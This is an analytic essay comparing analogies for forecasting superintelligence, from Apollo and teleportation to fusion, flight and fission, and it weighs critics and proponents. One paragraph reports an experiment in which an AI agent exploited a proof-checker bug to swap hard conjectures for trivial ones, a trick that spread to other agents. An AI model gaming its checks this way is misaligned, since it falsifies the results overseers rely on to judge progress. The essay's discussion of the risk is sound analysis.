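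The technology analyst Benedict Evans prefers to compare AI with the Apollo programme. In *Ways to think about AGI* (May 2024), he writes that Apollo's engineers had a theory of gravity and knew how far they had to go, whereas AI developers don't know why language models work so well, how much better they can get, or how much better they need to be. He still thinks AI might reach AGI, but he adds that nobody could plot people and ChatGPT on one chart and extend the line. METR's time horizon, published the next year, does put them on one chart, but the distance remains uncertain because test tasks differ from ordinary work. Evans's comparison is the most careful of these because he specifies what developers don't know.

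Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on AI's effects, argues against a treaty to ban superintelligence in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. Contrary to the article's subtitle, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist," governments do this fairly often. Many countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, though nobody is known to have cloned a person. These bans work because lawyers can define cloning. Kaplan's better objection is that no test can distinguish a superintelligent system from an ordinary one, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that does not.

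These critics are making different claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Comparison | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics forbids it | Perpetual motion | A design that known physics allows, or a natural example |
| Nobody knows the way | Faster-than-light travel, Apollo without a theory of gravity | A list of steps with a known method for each |
| It is too early for safety work or a ban | Turbojets in 1930 | A precaution or a rule that would work before the machine exists |
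| It does not deserve attention | Overpopulation on Mars | A fair chance of it within the lifetimes of people alive now |

Geoffrey Litt, a software designer who is not sceptical about AI, compares it to teleportation in order to think about side effects. In *AI as teleportation*, Litt (2025) imagines a cheap and reliable teleporter that reduces commuting and pollution, but also stops people from running into old friends on the street. He worries that AI summaries could have similar side effects on reading. He assumes that the technology works, so his essay has no bearing on whether it will.

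### Brooks on technologies without known limits

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, makes a deeper objection in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). Suppose someone brought Isaac Newton to the present and handed him an iPhone. It glows, plays music and shows him pages of his own *Principia*. Newton could not explain any of this, so he could not know what else the phone could do. He might expect it to work forever without recharging, or to turn lead into gold.

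Brooks thinks people are in the same position with AGI. Nobody knows how to build it, so nobody knows its limits, and anyone can claim it will do anything. When he raises doubts, people tell him he doesn't understand how powerful AGI will be. He answers that this is not an argument, because no evidence could refute it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier said in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) that the dispute "is really about religion". Even if that explains why some people believe AGI will be so powerful, they could still be right.

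Brooks is right about claims of unlimited power, because a forecaster who answers every practical objection with "a superintelligence would find a way" is no longer making a testable forecast. But other claims about superintelligence can be tested. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, sets an unusually concrete standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A prediction that such a system will exist by 2040 could turn out to be wrong.

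The study also lists limits that would apply to any machine. Signals can't travel faster than light, erasing information takes energy, and some experiments can't be hurried. No superintelligence will play provably perfect chess, because that would mean searching too many positions. Genewein and colleagues concede that such limits seldom settle practical questions. Chess programs beat every human without playing perfectly, and the list doesn't show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. Brooks's objection therefore still applies to most specific promises about what superintelligence would do.

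It also applies to confident claims that AGI is far away. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks wrote that an AI capable of malevolence would most likely take centuries, and then called the time scale of AI "a completely open question". If nobody knows enough about AGI to say what it could do, then probably nobody knows that it is centuries off.

### What brains prove and what they leave open

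The human brain is much better evidence for human-level AI than anything in nature is for teleportation, but according to an essay in Skeptic magazine, it is unclear how many parts of the solution are missing. Brooks is less sure that brains are evidence for AI. He warns in Robohub that brains and computation may not be the same thing, and he wants to see a simulation reproduce all of a simple worm's behaviour before he takes simulated human brains seriously.

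Other evidence suggests that human ability is not a natural ceiling, although the existence of brains does not itself show that a machine could go far beyond them. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and evolution selected it for survival and reproduction rather than for physics or programming. It is also far from the physical limits of computing. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. One common estimate puts the brain at around 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each operation erased a thousand bits, the physical limit would still allow nearly 7,000 times as much computing for the same power.

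More computing is not the same as more intelligence, and the room for improvement above human level varies by task. Nobody can be superhuman at noughts and crosses, because two careful children can already play it perfectly. Chess has more room, since the best programs rate roughly 700 points above the best human ever, who would be expected to score about 2 percent against them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that mathematics also has room, although a mathematician guided the AI.

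Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor see much less room for AI to surpass people in other fields. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Elections depend partly on chance, which greater intelligence cannot remove. Their prediction is valuable because researchers can test it. If it holds, a machine could be superhuman in science but only about as good as a capable team in politics.

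Organisations are also an example of intelligence greater than any one person's. A university or a large company can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. This shows that adding minds can add ability, though not that a single mind can be far more capable than a human one. Computers can copy a program much faster than people can train a colleague, so AI minds could be added more quickly than human ones.

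### Four routes past human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which AI might go from matching people to greatly exceeding them.

| Route | What it relies on | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power, larger models and more data | How much ability the extra scale would bring |
| New methods | Different networks or ways of training them | When anyone will find them |
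| Groups of agents | Many AI systems that divide up the work | How much better a group is than its members |
| Recursive improvement | AI that speeds up AI research | Whether progress accelerates or peters out |

Of the routes in the table, only scaling has a history that forecasters can fit a curve to. No one has measured how far the other routes have to go, so the table lists research directions but falls well short of a roadmap. Genewein and colleagues also report a fairly broad consensus that current methods will need additions even to reach AGI, such as a way for systems to retain what they learn.

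Once AGI exists, the route to superintelligence through groups of agents requires the fewest new ideas. Suppose a company has an AI as good as a human expert and runs 50,000 copies, each ten times as fast as a person. If the copies coordinate as well as people do, they finish ten years of work in one year and roughly meet the study's standard for superintelligence, though no single copy is smarter than an expert. But if one of those ten years is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up, the work takes 1.9 years, and even infinitely fast copies would need a full year.

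Running so many copies could become affordable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given job about threefold. They round the combined effect down to a fourfold fall in cost each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years, even if companies stopped raising their spending. However, they have measured some of these rates for only a few years, and the history of chips suggests that a ten-year forecast should come with a very wide range.

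The study lists seven possible obstacles: too little good data, rising costs, the limits of current methods, research that gets harder, concepts that AI can't invent, ability that people can't measure, and deliberate slowdowns. It leaves open how important each one is.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the obstacle about concepts with a thought experiment, in which a language model is trained on as much text as a modern one but with no science from Newton onward. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. The warning is reasonable, since today's models learn from concepts people have already formed. But no person of that time could have arrived at relativity either. It took more than two centuries, many generations of physicists and many observations, so the fair test is whether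 a large group of AI systems with laboratories could do the same.

Measurement could be a problem sooner. In an experiment the study describes, AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly to other agents. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Without the objectors, someone who looked only at the number of accepted proofs might have mistaken the cheating for a breakthrough. If AI becomes better than its examiners, people will have trouble telling real progress from such cheating.

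Genewein and colleagues nevertheless think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, at least when it works in groups. Google DeepMind wants to build AGI, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument about copies is still good, but it depends on a machine that nobody has built.

### Becker and Wood

The science journalist Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in cosmology, attacks the idea of superintelligence in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He calls AGI and superintelligence "extraordinarily ill-defined" in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, and says that nobody knows how to build them. He is particularly scornful of Sam Altman's suggestion that a superintelligence could solve climate change, comparing it to asking for three wishes. He thinks governments already have most of the technology they need but lack political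 agreement.

Becker also argues that growth must end. If energy use kept growing by 3 percent a year, it would reach all the energy on Earth in a couple of hundred years and the sun's whole output about a thousand years later. This is roughly right, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence, because the brain runs on 20 watts and a machine can outperform it without using a planet's worth of energy.

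Growth can also stop long before it reaches a physical limit. In MIT Technology Review, Brooks gives the example of the iPod. The storage people could buy for $400 rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. People already had room for all their music and didn't want to pay for more. The same could happen to AI if customers find that a cheaper, less capable model is good enough, though companies competing in research would probably keep paying for better ones.

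In a furious reply, *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* (2025), the futurist David Wood accuses Becker of attacking weak versions of his opponents' views. According to Wood, Becker assumes that superintelligence would require completely understanding and copying the brain, whereas developers now grow AI systems by training them. Wood also says that the danger doesn't depend on smooth exponential growth, only on enough further progress for AI to improve the design of its successors. He sees no reason for progress to stop at the level of the human brain.

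Wood's reply about brains is convincing, since engineers have already trained systems that do useful work without copying a brain. His list of possible improvements is weaker evidence, because better chips, more data and new kinds of network would all help but might not help enough. He also doesn't resolve Becker's complaint about definitions. He answers that what matters is whether AI escapes human understanding and control, but an incompetent system could do that too.

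Wood and Becker also disagree about what uncertainty implies. Wood says that Becker treats doubt about superintelligence as a reason to ignore it, and likens this to using the uncertainty in climate forecasts as an excuse to do nothing. The logic is sound, because a risk that nobody can calculate may still be large. But climate scientists understand how carbon dioxide warms the planet and have records of abrupt climate changes in the past. Nobody has comparable evidence about machines far more intelligent than people, so Wood's comparison makes the case for concern look better established than it is.

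### Planning only for what people can foresee

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more practical reason for not planning around superintelligence. Someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, they argue, could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial society, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They likewise describe a world with advanced AI and decline to look beyond it, because they think people will be better able to prepare for what comes next once that world arrives.

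The advice depends on their view that AI will not advance suddenly. Brooks shares this view, and expects people to meet annoying, arrogant and grumpy machines long before any evil superintelligence, and to adapt along the way. If this view is right, waiting does little harm and avoids a lot of wasted effort.

If they are wrong, the warning may come too late for preparations that take a long time. Governments signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. If AI went from clearly human-level to superintelligent in two or three years, a government that waited for clear evidence could not negotiate a similar agreement in time. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is too uncertain to show that a leap is coming, but it is a good reason to start preparations that are cheap or take a long time.

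### When an analogy carries weight

People who expect superintelligence use analogies as freely as their critics do, and both sides can choose from many past inventions that worked and many that failed. An analogy supports a forecast only if the cause of the earlier success or failure is also present in the new case.

Flight is a favourite comparison for AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard AI textbook that people succeeded at artificial flight when they stopped imitating birds and began studying aerodynamics. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that AI must copy the brain, because a machine can often do a job by a different method from an animal's. But aeroplanes flew because their wings produced enough lift, which engineers could measure in a wind tunnel. The success of aeroplanes can't show that language models have whatever intelligence requires.

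Brooks used flight to make the opposite point in 2014. People had built winged aircraft for more than a century before researchers got one to land on a branch, as birds do. He also told the writer Martin Ford that he was not afraid of superintelligence arriving soon, because no machine was anywhere near as good as an insect. Both examples show that some natural abilities are very hard to reproduce. But aircraft had transformed war and travel long before one could land on a branch, so a machine can be powerful or dangerous while still lacking an ability that animals have.

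People who compare AI with nuclear fission usually suggest that AI could take off as suddenly as a chain reaction. This would require a multiplication factor above 1, meaning that each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Fermi could measure this factor before his reactor ran, but nobody has measured it for AI, so the comparison describes a possibility without showing how likely it is.

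Wood imagines chimpanzees who reassure each other that humans can't be a threat, since no single scale ranks the two species. The analogy is an effective reply to the argument that superintelligence is impossible because intelligence isn't one number. But it is poor evidence about what a machine would do, because humans came to dominate chimpanzees through culture and cooperation over many thousands of years.

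Nuclear fusion is a better comparison for sceptics of superintelligence than teleportation, because it shows that a technology can have a natural example, a plan and steady funding and still take generations. Fusion powers the sun, and physicists know most of the steps to a power station and have good measures of progress. Governments have funded the work since the 1950s, but no fusion plant sells electricity yet. In 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules from a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers drew about a hundred times the pellet's output from the grid.

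Fusion has been delayed partly because a large machine can take more than a decade to build, so physicists get few chances to learn from one design before they commit to the next. AI largely avoids this problem because companies release new models every few months. But some parts of AI can only be tested slowly, such as research judgement or good behaviour over many years, and these could make AI's progress more like fusion's.

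### The five questions for teleportation and superintelligence

| Question | Teleporting a person | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Does known law permit it? | Apparently | Apparently, within limits far above the brain |
| Does nature contain an example? | No | Yes for human-level minds and for groups, no for a single mind far beyond human |
| Has anyone named the steps? | Only in outline, with no known method for scanning or rebuilding a body | Partly, with no agreed method for several of them |
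| Does the tracked measure follow the capability? | No | Up to a point, in subjects where people can check the answers |
| Is someone paying for the work? | No | Yes, on a very large scale |

Superintelligence and teleportation are both speculative technologies, because each has at least one missing step. The comparison is fair in that respect, and it is a useful correction for anyone who presents superintelligence as ordinary engineering. It is misleading in almost every other respect. For example, a physicist who teleports a photon twice as far learns hardly anything about moving a person, whereas an AI that does a longer piece of research by itself is doing more of the work that the four routes to superintelligence depend on.

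Superintelligence and human teleportation also differ in their funding. Governments and companies fund quantum teleportation to get secure networks and larger quantum computers, which they would want even if people could never be teleported. AI companies are paying for systems that some of them hope will lead to superintelligence.
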